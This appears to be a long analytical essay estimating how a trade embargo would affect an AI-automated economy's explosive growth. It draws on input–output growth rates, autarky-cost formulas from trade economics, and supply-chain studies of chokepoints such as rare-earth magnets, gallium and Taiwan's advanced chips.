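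Vasco Grilo, reposting Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, points out that these analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. Binder partly agrees, treating full automation as a premise in the series and granting that economists who expect slow growth may be right to doubt that premise.

### What "closed" leaves out

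Binder's economy exports nothing and makes all its own inputs, but its production methods are those of the United States, which imports a great deal. The tables record the dollar value of each good that an industry used in 2017, and the data appendix of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes no step that separates imported goods from domestic ones. The calculation therefore appears to treat an imported part as if an American factory had made it by the average American method for that class of goods.

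Equipment seems to get the same treatment. Binder assigns each type of asset to the industry that makes it, wherever the particular machine was built. A Dutch chip-printing machine would presumably count as machinery, and the model would expand its supply in the same way as that of any other machinery.

Suppose the country in the steel example has no steel mills. It uses a stock of 120 of machines to make 100 more, and exports 40 of those to pay for steel. Of the 60 it keeps, 12 replace worn-out machines and 48 add to the stock, so growth is again 48/120, or 0.40. The input–output method would find the same rate for this country as for the one with its own mills, because both use 40 of steel for every 100 of machines. But if trade stops, the country with mills keeps growing, while the one without can't make any more machines once its steel runs out, and it needs machines to build a mill.

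For many imports, Binder's treatment is still reasonable. The United States knows how to make furniture and clothing but imports them largely because foreign workers cost less. Full automation removes that reason. The country would have to build more factories of a type it already has, and the input–output tables are a fair guide to what those factories would require.

The treatment fails for goods that no firm in the country knows how to make. Learning to make them is the hardest part of surviving an embargo, but the calculation assumes that the country has already done so and has every industry it needs, in the right proportions. For example, New Zealand, with about five million people, has a calculated rate of 0.64, higher than that of the United States on the same tables. This does not mean that New Zealand could make its own chips and turbines if its trade stopped tomorrow.

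This also limits Binder's claim that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. The claim supports the argument that regulation would not stop an industrial explosion, since some other country would always allow it. That country could import its first robots and AI systems, whereas a country under embargo would have to develop its own.

An isolated country could return to older production methods, an advantage that Binder's main estimates leave out. Binder finds that the American economy of 1947 had more than twice the von Neumann growth rate of today's, because its factories used more workers and less machinery. With robots as cheap workers, some old methods would make sense again, and they would need fewer specialised machines from abroad. But robots and computer chips would still depend on modern industry, since there was no way to make them in 1947.

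### The first years

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services, and too few machines, to grow at its von Neumann rate. Binder therefore also models the transition, using a simpler table of 71 industries. In the model, a planner decides which industries to expand at each moment while keeping consumption at or above its present level.

Machinery and metals double within months because they start so small. Electricity takes longest because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment. Its output doubles in about four years and again in another two. Binder regards electricity output as probably the best single measure of the whole economy's size, since every industry uses energy. Doubling in four years means growing only 19% a year, so by this measure growth isn't explosive until after the first doubling, even without an embargo.

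The transition model holds net exports at their present level rather than closing the economy, so existing trade continues while the country makes everything beyond it at home. This assumption matters less as the economy grows, because a fixed quantity of imports becomes a smaller share of what industry uses. It matters a good deal at the start, when home production of machinery is smallest and imported machines and electronics help to build the first robots and factories.

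If that trade stopped, domestic factories would have to replace imports as well as supply everything the build-out needs. Goods once meant for export would stay at home, but fuel or aircraft parts would help much more than soybeans. None of Binder's published runs removes existing trade, so there is no estimate of how long this would delay the build-out.

An embargo might not delay explosive growth for very long if the country knew how to make everything. In a simplified version of the transition, the economy invests a fixed share of GDP in an automated sector, which also reinvests its own output. Total output doubles in about five years if that share is 13%, and in about twelve years if it is only 0.1%. Starting with far fewer resources therefore delays growth by years rather than decades, because most of the automated sector's growth soon comes from its own output. In the full model too,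 an embargo could delay fast growth but not prevent it, since the model includes a method for making every good.

### When domestic deposits are poor

In one test, Binder asks what happens as mines and wells exhaust their best deposits and need more equipment per tonne. The test can also serve as a rough stand-in for losing foreign raw materials, though this is an inference and Binder does not use it that way. An isolated country might face the same problem sooner, because it would have to turn to poor domestic deposits that it now leaves untouched.

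| Equipment needed per unit of output, compared with today | Growth if all mining and drilling is affected | Growth if only oil and gas are affected | Growth if only copper, nickel, lead and zinc are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 5 times | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 10 times | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 20 times | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

The rates are for round-the-clock operation and include the cost of robots and computing, but not construction delays or consumption. If the economy needs five times as much equipment, growth is still explosive as long as the country reinvests everything. If it needs twenty times as much, the growth rate of 0.17 amounts to 18% a year, well short of explosive.

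Most of the damage to growth comes from oil and gas. Poor copper deposits would hardly matter, because copper mining uses so little of the economy's equipment. A country short of oil could also run its economy entirely on electricity. With the costs Binder projects for 2030, such an economy would grow at 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, or at 0.50 with nuclear power. The loss is large, but growth could still be explosive. China has more reason than the United States to care about this because it imports a lot of crude oil.

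The test cannot account for a mineral deposit that a country lacks. It also groups metals together, so it cannot show a shortage of any one metal. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that dysprosium, which high-temperature magnets need, comes mainly from southern China and Myanmar. A country without dysprosium would have to use much weaker magnets or redesign its motors.

### Expensive parts and missing parts

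A simple calculation separates parts that a country can make at a high cost from parts that it cannot make at all. Suppose that equipment produces new equipment worth 0.69 of its own value each year, and that 0.10 of it wears out. It then grows at 0.59, the same as Binder's round-the-clock estimate. Now suppose that a tenth of the cost of new equipment is imported parts, and that after an embargo these cost five times as much to make at home. Equipment that used to cost 1 now costs 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. It still produces as much as before, so growth falls to 0.69/1.4 − 0.10, or 0.39. More generally, if imported parts are a share m of the cost and become c times as expensive,

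growth = 0.69 / (1 + m(c − 1)) − 0.10

| Imported share of equipment cost | Home cost 2 times as high | 5 times | 10 times | 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.09 | −0.06 |

These illustrative numbers suggest how much extra cost an explosive economy might bear. If imported parts make up a tenth of its equipment cost, the economy stays explosive until those parts cost about ten times as much. If they make up 1%, they could cost ninety times as much. These margins assume that the economy reinvests all its output. If people consumed half of net output, every rate in the table would halve, and an economy that imported a tenth would reach the threshold once the parts doubled in cost.

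If the country cannot make a part at all, growth stops when its stockpile of that part runs out. Stockpiles also run out faster in an explosively growing economy, because it uses more of everything each month. At a growth rate of 0.59, a stockpile that would last five years at today's rate of use runs out after 2.3 years. If the country needed two years to learn to make the part, it would need a stockpile of nearly four years' worth at today's rate of use to keep growing at full speed in the meantime, compared with just over two years' worth for a country growing at 2%.

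If a country had no stockpile of the part and took two years to learn to make it, its equipment would shrink by about 18% through wear. Recovery would take about four months after production resumed, making the total delay about two years and four months, though it could be shorter if the country stripped parts from idle machines. Nearly all of the delay would be time spent learning to make the part, and an input–output table contains no information about how long that takes.

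### Factories that copy themselves

Engineers who design self-replicating factories for space have studied much the same problem, because sending parts from Earth is expensive. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) defines closure as the ability to copy every part of such a system in space, without further supplies from Earth. Full closure is hard because launch costs limit the weight of the first shipment, and a light set of machines cannot make all of its own parts.

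One way round this is to avoid full closure and keep importing the parts that are hardest to make, much as countries do now. Another is to use the simplest system that can copy itself. A third is to start with machines that cannot copy themselves and have each generation build a more capable one, until the system needs nothing from outside. A leading country that used its last years of open trade to replace imports one at a time would be following the third strategy.

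*Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) explains that a more complex system can usually work from simpler parts or even raw materials, but then there is more of it to reproduce. This difficulty is acute for an AI economy, because the advanced chips that let it do without human workers are made in factories that it must also reproduce.

Measuring by weight can also overstate how close a system is to closure. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev 2026) considers one line of products, of which a space settlement would otherwise import 1,000 tonnes from Earth over ten years. A pilot plant that takes three years to bring into operation and then makes 100 tonnes a year locally cuts these deliveries by 58%, to 419 tonnes. But the plant still needs imported inputs, and extra structural metal cannot replace a missing sensor or catalyst.

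Turyshev therefore keeps separate accounts for each essential material. Without deliveries, a material lasts for

(stock − minimum safe stock) / (yearly use and losses − yearly local production)

years, and the settlement can survive only as long as the essential item that runs out first. Larger stores postpone that date, but if local production stays below what the settlement uses, they cannot remove it. In the same way, how long a country could last under an embargo depends on its worst single item and not on its total imports.

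Binder's tables cannot identify that item because they group millions of products into 398 industries, so a part that only one foreign firm makes is averaged with the rest of its industry. A reader of the series suggested advanced chips as a possible bottleneck. Binder, posting as djbinder, doubted this, arguing that chips make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs and that building more chip factories could compensate for long construction times, but conceded that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry.

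This is a good reply for a country that already has the technology. But building more chip factories does not help a country that has never made the machines inside them, and even AGI might not be able to work out how to make them by thought alone. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* points out that nobody fully understands how the thousands of manufacturing steps interact, so engineers have to run real wafers to find out what causes defects. An advanced chip takes about three months to pass through a factory, so a mistake in an early step may not show up until months later.

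## Trade models of what closing the border costs

Trade economists can estimate the cost of autarky from how readily buyers switch to home goods when foreign ones become a little more expensive, without studying each import. Buyers who switch easily would presumably lose little if the imports disappeared. The resulting estimates range from under 1% to 13% of income for the United States and reach 24% for China. Even the highest are far below the two-thirds in Davidson's illustration. An economy growing explosively would make up such losses within months, provided the embargo did not also slow its growth.

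### A loss from two numbers

Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that a large family of trade models gives the same answer to how much real income a country would lose in autarky:

loss = 1 − λ^(1/ε)

Here λ is the share of a country's spending that goes to domestic goods. The trade elasticity, ε, measures how strongly imports respond to their cost. If ε is 5 and imports become 1% more expensive, spending on them falls by about 5% relative to spending on domestic goods.

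The reasoning is easiest to follow if each country makes one distinctive good. Closing the border doesn't change what the country can produce, so the country loses only because imports become more expensive and eventually unobtainable. A small percentage rise in import prices lowers real income by that percentage times the share of spending on imports. It also shifts spending towards home goods, by an amount that depends on ε. At any level of import prices, each 1% increase in the share of spending on home goods therefore goes with a 1/ε percent fall in real income. That share is 100% in autarky, so adding up these small losses as it rises from λ to 100% gives the formula.

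A country with a home share of spending λ = 0.9 and a trade elasticity ε = 5 would keep 0.9^(1/5), or 97.9%, of its real income if all trade stopped. The loss of about 2% is much smaller than the 10% of spending that went on imports, because home goods replace most of what the country can no longer import. If a partial embargo left it enough foreign suppliers that the home share rose only to 95%, it would lose 1.1%.

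For the United States in 2000, with λ = 0.93 and elasticities between 5 and 10, Arkolakis and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 0.7 to 1.4%. *The US Gains from Trade* (Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, 2018) uses data for 2014, when about 8% of US spending went to imports. (Imports were 14% of GDP, but total spending is larger than GDP because it also counts what firms buy from one another.) It estimates a loss of 1.7% with an elasticity of 5, the median estimate in the literature. The loss is 4.1% with an elasticity of 2 and 0.7% with an elasticity of 12.

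### Why richer models give larger losses

The simple formula ignores the goods that firms use up in making other goods. A truck maker that loses foreign steel has to charge more for trucks, and mines that use the trucks then have to charge more for ore. If such inputs make up half of all costs, the original loss of 2.1% adds a further 1.05% in the next round, then about 0.5%, and so on, for a total of about 4%. *Trade Theory with Numbers* (Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, 2013) gives the exact version, in which the exponent becomes 1/(ε(1 − α)), where α is the share of inputs in costs. With α = 0.5, the loss is 4.1%.

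Averaging across industries hides the imports that matter most. Suppose two industries each take half of a country's spending and each has a home share of 90%, but one has a trade elasticity of 9 and the other has 1. The average elasticity is 5, so the simple formula still gives a loss of about 2%. But the loss depends on the average of 1/ε across the two industries, which is 0.56, rather than on 1/5, which is 0.2. The true loss is 5.7%, and nine-tenths of it comes from the industry whose imports are hard to replace. The economists Levchenko and Zhang found that single-industry formulas understate the gains from trade by as much as two-thirds.

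Both corrections raise the estimated loss for the United States. Using data for 2008, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare report a loss of 1.8% in a model with one industry, 4.4% with many industries, and 8.3% when the model also includes the inputs that industries buy from one another. Smaller countries lose far more. For Belgium, going from one industry to many raises the estimated loss from 7.5% to 32.7%.

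*Why Trade Matters After All* (Ossa 2012) uses a much finer division into 252 industries, with trade data for 2007. It estimates that trade raises real income above its autarky level by 13.5% in the United States and 30.8% in China, including Hong Kong, which means that autarky would lower their incomes by about 12% and 24%. Given the uncertainty about the elasticities, the estimated loss ranges from 10% to 13% for the United States and from 21% to 26% for China. With a single average elasticity, the same data give losses of 6% and 12%, so most of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. Trade was a larger part of China's economy in 2007 than it is now, so 24% is probably too high for today.

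A few industries account for most of these losses. On average across countries, the most important tenth of industries contributes about 90% of the gains from trade (measured in logarithms). If China fits that average, a ban on trade in those industries' goods alone would reduce its income by roughly 21%, almost as much as ending all trade. But if China learned to replace those goods before an embargo, losing trade in all other goods would reduce its income by only about 3%.

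### Inputs that are hard to replace

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace a scarce input with another. If the elasticity is 2, a 1% rise in an input's relative price leads firms to use about 2% less of it relative to other inputs. When the elasticity is above one, firms spend a smaller share of their budget on an input as its price rises. When it is below one, they spend a larger share, because they can't cut back enough to offset the higher price.

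The table shows how much output a country would lose if an input that makes up 5% of its costs became more expensive. The figures are illustrative and assume the elasticity is the same at every price.

| Rise in the input's cost | Elasticity of 2 | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5% | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| 10 times | 4.5% | 11% | 25% |
| 100 times | 5.0% | 21% | 74% |

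With an elasticity of substitution of 2, the loss never exceeds 5%, because that is all the country would lose by doing without the input entirely. With an elasticity of 0.2, losing a cheap input can stop most of the economy. The elasticity hardly matters for small price rises, so evidence from ordinary tariffs is a poor guide to the effects of an embargo.

In *Networks, Barriers, and Trade*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) estimated the cost of autarky when industries can't easily substitute one kind of input for another. They show that closing the border has the same effect as a fall in the productivity of every industry that imports. For example, if a country bought half of its machinery abroad and the trade elasticity for machinery were 2, losing those imports would have the same effect as a 29% fall in productivity in making machinery. How far the damage spreads depends on whether other industries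 can use less machinery. Baqaee and Farhi set the elasticity of substitution between inputs from different industries at 0.2, in line with the evidence.

Their estimate for the United States is 4.5% without traded inputs and 9.1% with them. Low elasticities raise it to 13.0%. Mexico, which trades much more for its size, goes from 11.5% to 16.2% and then to 44.5%. For Japan, low elasticities hardly matter and raise the loss only from 5.2% to 5.7%. (They give no figure for China.)

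Baqaee and Farhi use energy to explain when low elasticities do the most damage. Households can limit the loss by buying other goods if only some goods need a lot of energy, but not if every industry needs it. In an automated economy, computing would be such an input, because every industry would use it in place of workers. In the version published five years later, Baqaee and Farhi (2024) show that losing trade also does much more damage if industries become less efficient as they expand. An isolated country would probably face this problem too, because it would have to quickly expand the industries that replace its imports.

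Even the highest estimates assume that a country can make some version of every good. Ossa's method for estimating elasticities assumes that goods from different countries are substitutes. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare point out that in models like theirs, which give every industry a fixed share of spending, the loss grows without limit as a country's output in any industry approaches zero. But the data, like Binder's tables, combine chip-printing machines with machinery that the country does make, so the loss looks modest.

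The estimates also apply to an economy that has finished adjusting to the loss of trade. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare note that workers and equipment take time to move between industries, so the losses from a sudden break would be larger at first. They think leaving natural resources out of the models makes little difference for the United States, because it has large deposits of its own. Countries that depend on a few foreign minerals could lose much more than the standard models predict.

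### From lost output to lost time

A level loss delays an economy by the time it needs to regain its old size:

delay = ln(1/(1 − loss)) / growth rate

In the table, 0.26 is the threshold for explosive growth and 0.59 is Binder's round-the-clock estimate.

| Loss of output | Delay at 0.02 | Delay at 0.26 | Delay at 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 year | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 4% | 2 years | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
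| 13% | 7 years | 6 months | 3 months |
| 24% | 14 years | 13 months | 6 months |
| Two-thirds | 55 years | 4.2 years | 1.9 years |

By this measure, autarky would be a minor setback for a leader that was already growing explosively. Even the largest estimated loss for China would delay it by about a year at the threshold and half a year at Binder's rate. But this assumes that the embargo doesn't lower the growth rate, which isn't true on Davidson's curve, for example.

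### Whether the growth rate would survive

The assumption is reasonable for an ordinary economy, whose long-run growth comes mainly from new technology. Less productive factories make such an economy poorer, but new techniques can still improve them by 2% a year. An automated economy, however, grows by turning its output into more machines. If each machine produces less, the economy adds fewer machines each year, so the loss lowers its growth rate as well as its level of output.

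The earlier example, in which equipment produces new equipment worth 0.69 of its value each year and 0.10 of it wears out, gives a rough idea of how much autarky would slow growth. If autarky cuts what the equipment produces by 4%, growth falls from 0.59 to 0.56. At first, output is four weeks behind where it would have been. After ten years it is more than six months behind and 27% lower. A loss of 13% cuts growth to 0.50, and one of 24% cuts it to 0.42. With compounding, these rates are 65% and 53% a year, which is still explosive.

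The margin above the threshold is much thinner if half of net output is consumed. Growth would be 34% a year under open trade, 28% after a loss of 13%, and 24% after a loss of 24%, so the larger estimates of the loss would put growth just below the threshold. After a loss of two-thirds, growth would be only 14% a year even if the country reinvested everything.

These rates may be too high, because they rest on the assumption that autarky raises the price of machinery no more than the price of other goods. Countries trade machinery much more than haircuts or housing, so autarky would probably raise the cost of investment more than the cost of living. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare cite a model by Ravikumar, Santacreu and Sposi in which the gains from a 20% cut in trade costs are 23% larger when the model includes investment. An economy growing explosively would invest far more of its output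 than the economies in that model do.

Isolation could also slow technological progress. Rivera-Batiz and Romer (1991), in *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth*, studied two identical countries whose growth comes from research. In one version of their model, researchers build on every idea they know of:

new ideas in a year = δ × researchers × known ideas

where δ measures how productive researchers are. Suppose that the two countries have made different discoveries and stop sharing them. Each country's researchers then know half as many ideas and produce half as many new ones, so growth falls by at least half and stays lower. But trade in goods doesn't affect the growth rate in this version. A larger market makes an invention more profitable, but it also raises the wages that factories pay for the skilled people who could have done research, and the two effects cancel.

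In their other version, research uses the same goods as the rest of the economy, including foreign equipment. Closing the border to goods then lowers the growth rate even if every idea still gets through. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare give the general condition, which is that trade speeds up growth only if it makes innovation cheaper relative to production. They describe the evidence on whether it does as "meager and contradictory". European firms seem to have innovated more when Chinese competition increased, while American firms seem to have innovated less. (Neither result shows what happens to a country that loses foreign equipment for its research.)

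Lost ideas would probably matter less if AI did the research. Many later growth models, including Erdil and Besiroglu's, assume that new ideas get harder to find. In these models, losing foreign ideas slows growth only until home research grows enough to replace them. If a leader did a quarter of the world's research and lost access to all the rest, it would have to quadruple its own research to replace what it lost. With AI research effort growing at a continuous rate of 0.59 a year, that would take a little over two years.

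Losing equipment imports would matter more, because AI researchers run on chips and electricity. If an embargo made chips ten times as expensive, a given budget would buy little more than a tenth as many new AI researchers, even if ideas still moved freely. Research would continue on the chips already in use, but it would expand much more slowly. A country that automates research therefore depends more on its chip suppliers, even though it needs fewer foreign scientists.

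### How trade can hold a leader back

Trade can also restrain a country that grows much faster than its customers. In Acemoglu and Ventura's *The World Income Distribution* (2002), each country makes different goods and needs all of them to invest. A country that builds up capital faster than the rest has to cut its prices to sell its growing output. Each unit of its exports then buys fewer foreign goods, so investment becomes more expensive and growth slows until, in the long run, it matches the world's.

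Suppose that foreign incomes grow by 3% a year and the leading country wants to sell 30% more abroad each year. If the elasticity of substitution between its goods and other countries' goods is 6, it has to cut its prices by about 3.8% a year relative to theirs. If the elasticity is 2, it has to cut them by about 11% a year, so its imports can grow by only about 16% a year.

Falling export prices reduce what the leader gains from trade, but that doesn't mean an embargo would help it. As long as the leader can make its own version of a good, it can stop importing the good when the foreign version becomes too expensive. An embargo removes that choice and forces it to use the home version immediately. In the standard formula, autarky never makes a country better off, although the loss shrinks as imports become less important. If growth reduced the leader's import share from 10% to 2%, autarky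 would cost it 0.4% of its income instead of 2.1%. Some growth models are exceptions because they allow trade to push a country into industries where it learns little, and an embargo could then speed up its growth.

Acemoglu and Ventura's mechanism would mostly disappear if AI allowed the leader to make whatever it now imports, because the leader would no longer need foreign goods to invest. The mechanism would still apply to goods that only foreigners can make. If the foreign factories that made a vital machine expanded by only 5% a year, a leader growing at 30% would soon run short of it even under open trade. The leader's growth would then already be slower than in Binder's calculation, so an embargo would reduce it by less, though the leader would still be better off with a slowly growing supply than with none.

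### What a divided world would cost

Most official studies consider trade fragmentation, which is probably more likely than autarky. *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* (Aiyar et al., IMF, 2023) puts the cost at 0.2% of world output if the division is limited and economies adjust easily, and at almost 7% if it is severe and adjustment is costly. If the blocs also stopped sharing technology, some countries could lose 8 to 12% of their output.

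Góes and Bekkers (2022), at the World Trade Organization (WTO), modelled lost technology diffusion directly in *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*. In their model, firms learn techniques from the foreign inputs they buy, so a country that stops importing from advanced economies also stops learning from them. Splitting the world into an eastern and a western bloc cuts welfare by as much as 12% in some regions, and poorer regions lose the most because they have the most to learn. A country at the technological frontier has less to lose this way than its rivals, which supports the idea that isolation could preserve its lead.

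A recent paper, *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation and Artificial Intelligence* (Toledo and Montes-Rojas, 2026), adds AI by modelling two large economies that produce with labour, ordinary capital and AI capital, such as data centres. Political distance makes it more expensive to hold assets across the border, which reduces investment and makes AI harder to adopt. Moderate fragmentation lowers lifetime consumption by 0.42% to 1.02%. In the extreme case the loss is 5.3 times as large, or roughly 2 to 5%. Countries that lag in AI lose more than the leaders because they depend more on foreign capital and technology to catch up. The paper also cites a 2025 IMF estimate that world output would be 0.4 to 1% lower by 2027.

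These losses are no larger than the estimates for autarky, and at explosive growth rates they would delay growth by a few weeks or months. But Toledo and Montes-Rojas model AI as another kind of capital that firms combine with human labour, and it doesn't set off a feedback loop. Fragmentation in their model also raises the cost of investing abroad but doesn't block any particular good, so even the extreme case is closer to a heavy tax than to an embargo.

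## Studies of the imports an AI leader cannot quickly replace

Supply-chain studies identify goods that only a few countries, and sometimes a single firm, can supply. Most consider an ordinary economy that loses one import for a year, but they still indicate which imports an isolated AI leader would run short of first and which it might replace before its stocks ran out.

### From ore to data centre

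An AI data centre depends on tiny amounts of several metals. Gallium and germanium go into high-frequency chips and fibre-optic cables. Rare earths, a group of 17 chemically similar elements, go into strong magnets for motors, fans and disk drives. Robots would need far more of these magnets, because most of their joints contain a motor.

China dominates the supply of all these metals. It made 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to the US Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026), and supplies 60% of the germanium, according to *China's germanium, gallium ban could cost the US $3.4 billion*. For the rare earths used in magnets, the International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* reports that China accounted for 60% of mining, 91% of refining and 94% of magnet production in 2024.

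China's share is lowest in mining because the ore is not especially rare. It is harder to separate the elements, which behave almost identically, and then turn them into metal and magnets. The United States mines rare earths, but 70% of its rare-earth imports come from China. *US mineral supply chains remain exposed to China chokehold* reports, using Geological Survey figures, that the country also imports all its gallium and yttrium.

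Making the chips involves a different set of countries. Printing the finest circuits requires lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of these machines, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026). Japan makes roughly 90% of the photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that lithography machines print on. Chip plants also need helium, much of it from Qatar.

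Taiwan makes 62% of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculations, according to Bloomberg Economics (2026). Its largest chipmaker, TSMC, has committed $165 billion to build up to six plants in Arizona. Even so, the Council on Foreign Relations expects the US to have only about 28% of leading-edge chip manufacturing by 2032.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three firms make nearly all of the most advanced kind: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron, an American company with many of its plants in Asia. A packaging plant then joins the memory and processor into one unit. TSMC does most of this work in Taiwan, so a processor made in Arizona may still have to be shipped there for packaging.

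A data centre needs large transformers to bring grid electricity down to a usable voltage. The United States imports most of its large transformers, while China makes its own and generates twice as much electricity as the United States.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | Buys them from the Netherlands | Cannot buy them |
| Most advanced logic chips | Imports most of them from Taiwan | Lacks them, but makes many older chips |
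| High-bandwidth memory | Has one of the three leading firms | Home firms trail the leaders |
| Advanced packaging | Relies mainly on Taiwan | Home firms trail the leaders |
| Photoresists | Relies mainly on Japan | Relies mainly on Japan |
| Gallium | Imports all of it | Makes nearly all of the world's supply |
| Germanium | Has some production and recycling | Makes most of the world's supply |
| Rare-earth magnets | Mines ore, but refines little of it | Makes nearly all of the world's supply |
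| Large transformers | Imports most of them | Makes its own |
| Crude oil | Is a very large producer | Imports most of what it uses |

If China alone stopped trading with the United States, American firms would lose magnets and refined metals but keep their Dutch, Taiwanese, Korean and Japanese suppliers. If those countries joined the embargo, American firms would lose those suppliers too. Export controls have already cut China off from some of its chip suppliers, so a wider embargo would take away less of its advanced computing and more of its oil.

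Oil is probably easier to do without than lithography, since Binder calculates that an all-electric economy could still grow explosively. Ships, aircraft and chemical plants would take longer to convert than cars.

A country can depend on imports indirectly. It could have its own copper mines and refineries and still run short of copper because it lacked sulphuric acid, which refiners make from sulphur and use to process copper, lithium and rare earths. About half of the world's seaborne sulphur passes through the Strait of Hormuz. After war closed the strait in 2026, China curbed its exports of sulphuric acid. Prices rose so far that acid became the largest cost of producing some minerals, according to the IEA.

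### What losing one mineral would cost

Nassar, Pineault and colleagues (2025) estimated how much output the United States would lose if one country stopped supplying it with one mineral for a year. Their study, *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals*, which they wrote for the US Geological Survey, covers 84 minerals and more than 1,200 such cutoffs.

The calculation starts with the quantity that the United States would no longer receive, including supplies that used to arrive through third countries. Other producers then use their spare capacity, which takes six months to reach full output. If a shortfall remains, the price rises until buyers want no more than is available:

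new price / old price = (1 − shortfall)^(1/ε)

Here ε is the price elasticity of demand, a negative number that measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises. With an elasticity of −0.2, a 20% shortfall triples the price. Finally, the model uses a table of 402 industries to find the pattern of production that stays closest to the original while using less of the mineral.

The losses are small for an economy of almost $28 trillion. Losing Chinese gallium cuts US output by $1.4 billion, and losing Chinese germanium cuts it by $0.8 billion. The loss is $1.8 billion for terbium and $1.6 billion for dysprosium, two heavy rare earths used in magnets. Samarium, another magnet metal, accounts for the largest loss of any mineral from China, at $4.5 billion. Losing South African rhodium, which car makers use in catalytic converters, causes by far the largest loss overall, at $64 billion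 or about 0.2% of GDP. Most of the rhodium loss comes from higher prices, whereas nearly nine-tenths of the gallium loss comes from factories producing less.

The losses for all the minerals that China had restricted when the study appeared add up to roughly $14 billion, or 0.05% of US GDP. The true total could be higher if firms could no longer replace one scarce metal with another. It could also be lower, because a factory already stopped for lack of one metal loses nothing more when a second runs out. *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier version of the model and put the loss at $3.1 billion for gallium, $0.4 billion for germanium and $3.4 billion for both together, slightly less than the two separate losses combined.

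The two versions also show how uncertain such estimates are. From the earlier version to the later one, the estimated gallium loss fell by more than half and the germanium loss doubled. The earlier version predicted that a total ban would raise gallium prices by more than 150% and germanium prices by 26%, according to The Northern Miner's *China germanium, gallium ban could cost US$3.4B*. Gallium now costs about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. These figures compare two markets rather than prices over time, but they suggest that replacement is harder than the model implied.

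The IEA estimates that if China fully enforced the rare-earth controls it announced in October 2025 and later suspended, production worth $6.5 trillion a year outside China would be at risk, including over $1.5 trillion in the United States. This is about a hundred times the total from the Geological Survey's model.

Most of the difference comes from what the two studies measure. The IEA counts the value of all the cars, electronics, aircraft and other products that depend on Chinese rare earths, which could stop being made if nothing replaced those rare earths. Nassar and colleagues assume that other countries keep supplying the United States, and that it gets its usual share of whatever remains. If those countries also refused to sell, the loss would rise towards the IEA's higher estimate.

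### Why a cheap part can stop an expensive product

A car maker can't sell a car without a steering motor, and the motor won't work without its magnets. Supply-chain specialists call such a part a "golden screw". The damage from losing it depends on the value of the car and hardly at all on the price of the magnet.

Rare earths make up about 40% of the cost of a permanent magnet but less than 1% of a vehicle's value. According to the IEA, tripling their price would raise the cost of a car by 0.1%. If costs kept rising in proportion, a hundredfold increase would add only about 5%. Buyers would readily pay that if they could get the metal, but in a complete cutoff none would be for sale.

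The low price also makes domestic production affordable, however inefficient it is at first. Refineries outside the dominant supplier cost 20 to 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. As with the imported parts in the earlier example, these extra costs would matter very little to an isolated leader.

Stockpiles of these metals are cheap for the same reason. The IEA estimates that holding a year's supply of magnet rare earths for all countries outside China would have a net cost of about $200 million. Covering 11 high-risk materials would cost less than $900 million a year.

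But an explosively growing economy would use up a year's supply in about nine months if demand grew at a rate of 0.59 a year, and in seven and a half months if robot production doubled demand every six months. Using less could make the supply last longer. After China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, Japan cut its total use by 30%, enough to make a year's supply last about 17 months at constant output.

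### Losing Taiwan's chips

A chip shortage would do much more damage than a shortage of any one metal. Bloomberg Economics modelled a year-long Chinese blockade of Taiwan and a year-long war that draws in the United States. Losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones.

In the model, products cannot be made without their chips, so production falls about as much as the chip supply. In the blockade scenario, output of smartphones and other advanced electronics falls by 60%, and output of products that use older chips, including cars, falls by 30%. In the war scenario, China also stops exporting chips, and chipmakers elsewhere lose access to materials and shipping. Output outside China falls by 75% for advanced electronics and 65% for other industries that use chips. The model also includes losses to suppliers, such as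 metal producers that sell to car makers, and losses from reduced trade and falling financial markets.

| Fall in GDP in the first year | United States | China | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher tensions without a crisis | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Blockade of Taiwan | 3.2% | 8.9% | 5.3% |
| War over Taiwan | 6.6% | 11% | 9.6% |

If every chip-dependent industry stopped, the war would cost the world more than 15% of its output. A confidential 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, estimated similar losses of 11% for the United States and 16% for China, according to Ground News' *Secret Report Warned Taiwan Chip Loss Would Rival Great Depression*. Walters, writing earlier for the Hudson Institute, estimated that a disruption could affect up to 8% of US output. Rhodium Group, a research firm, warns that crucial data on chip supply chains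 are not public, so all of these figures are rough.

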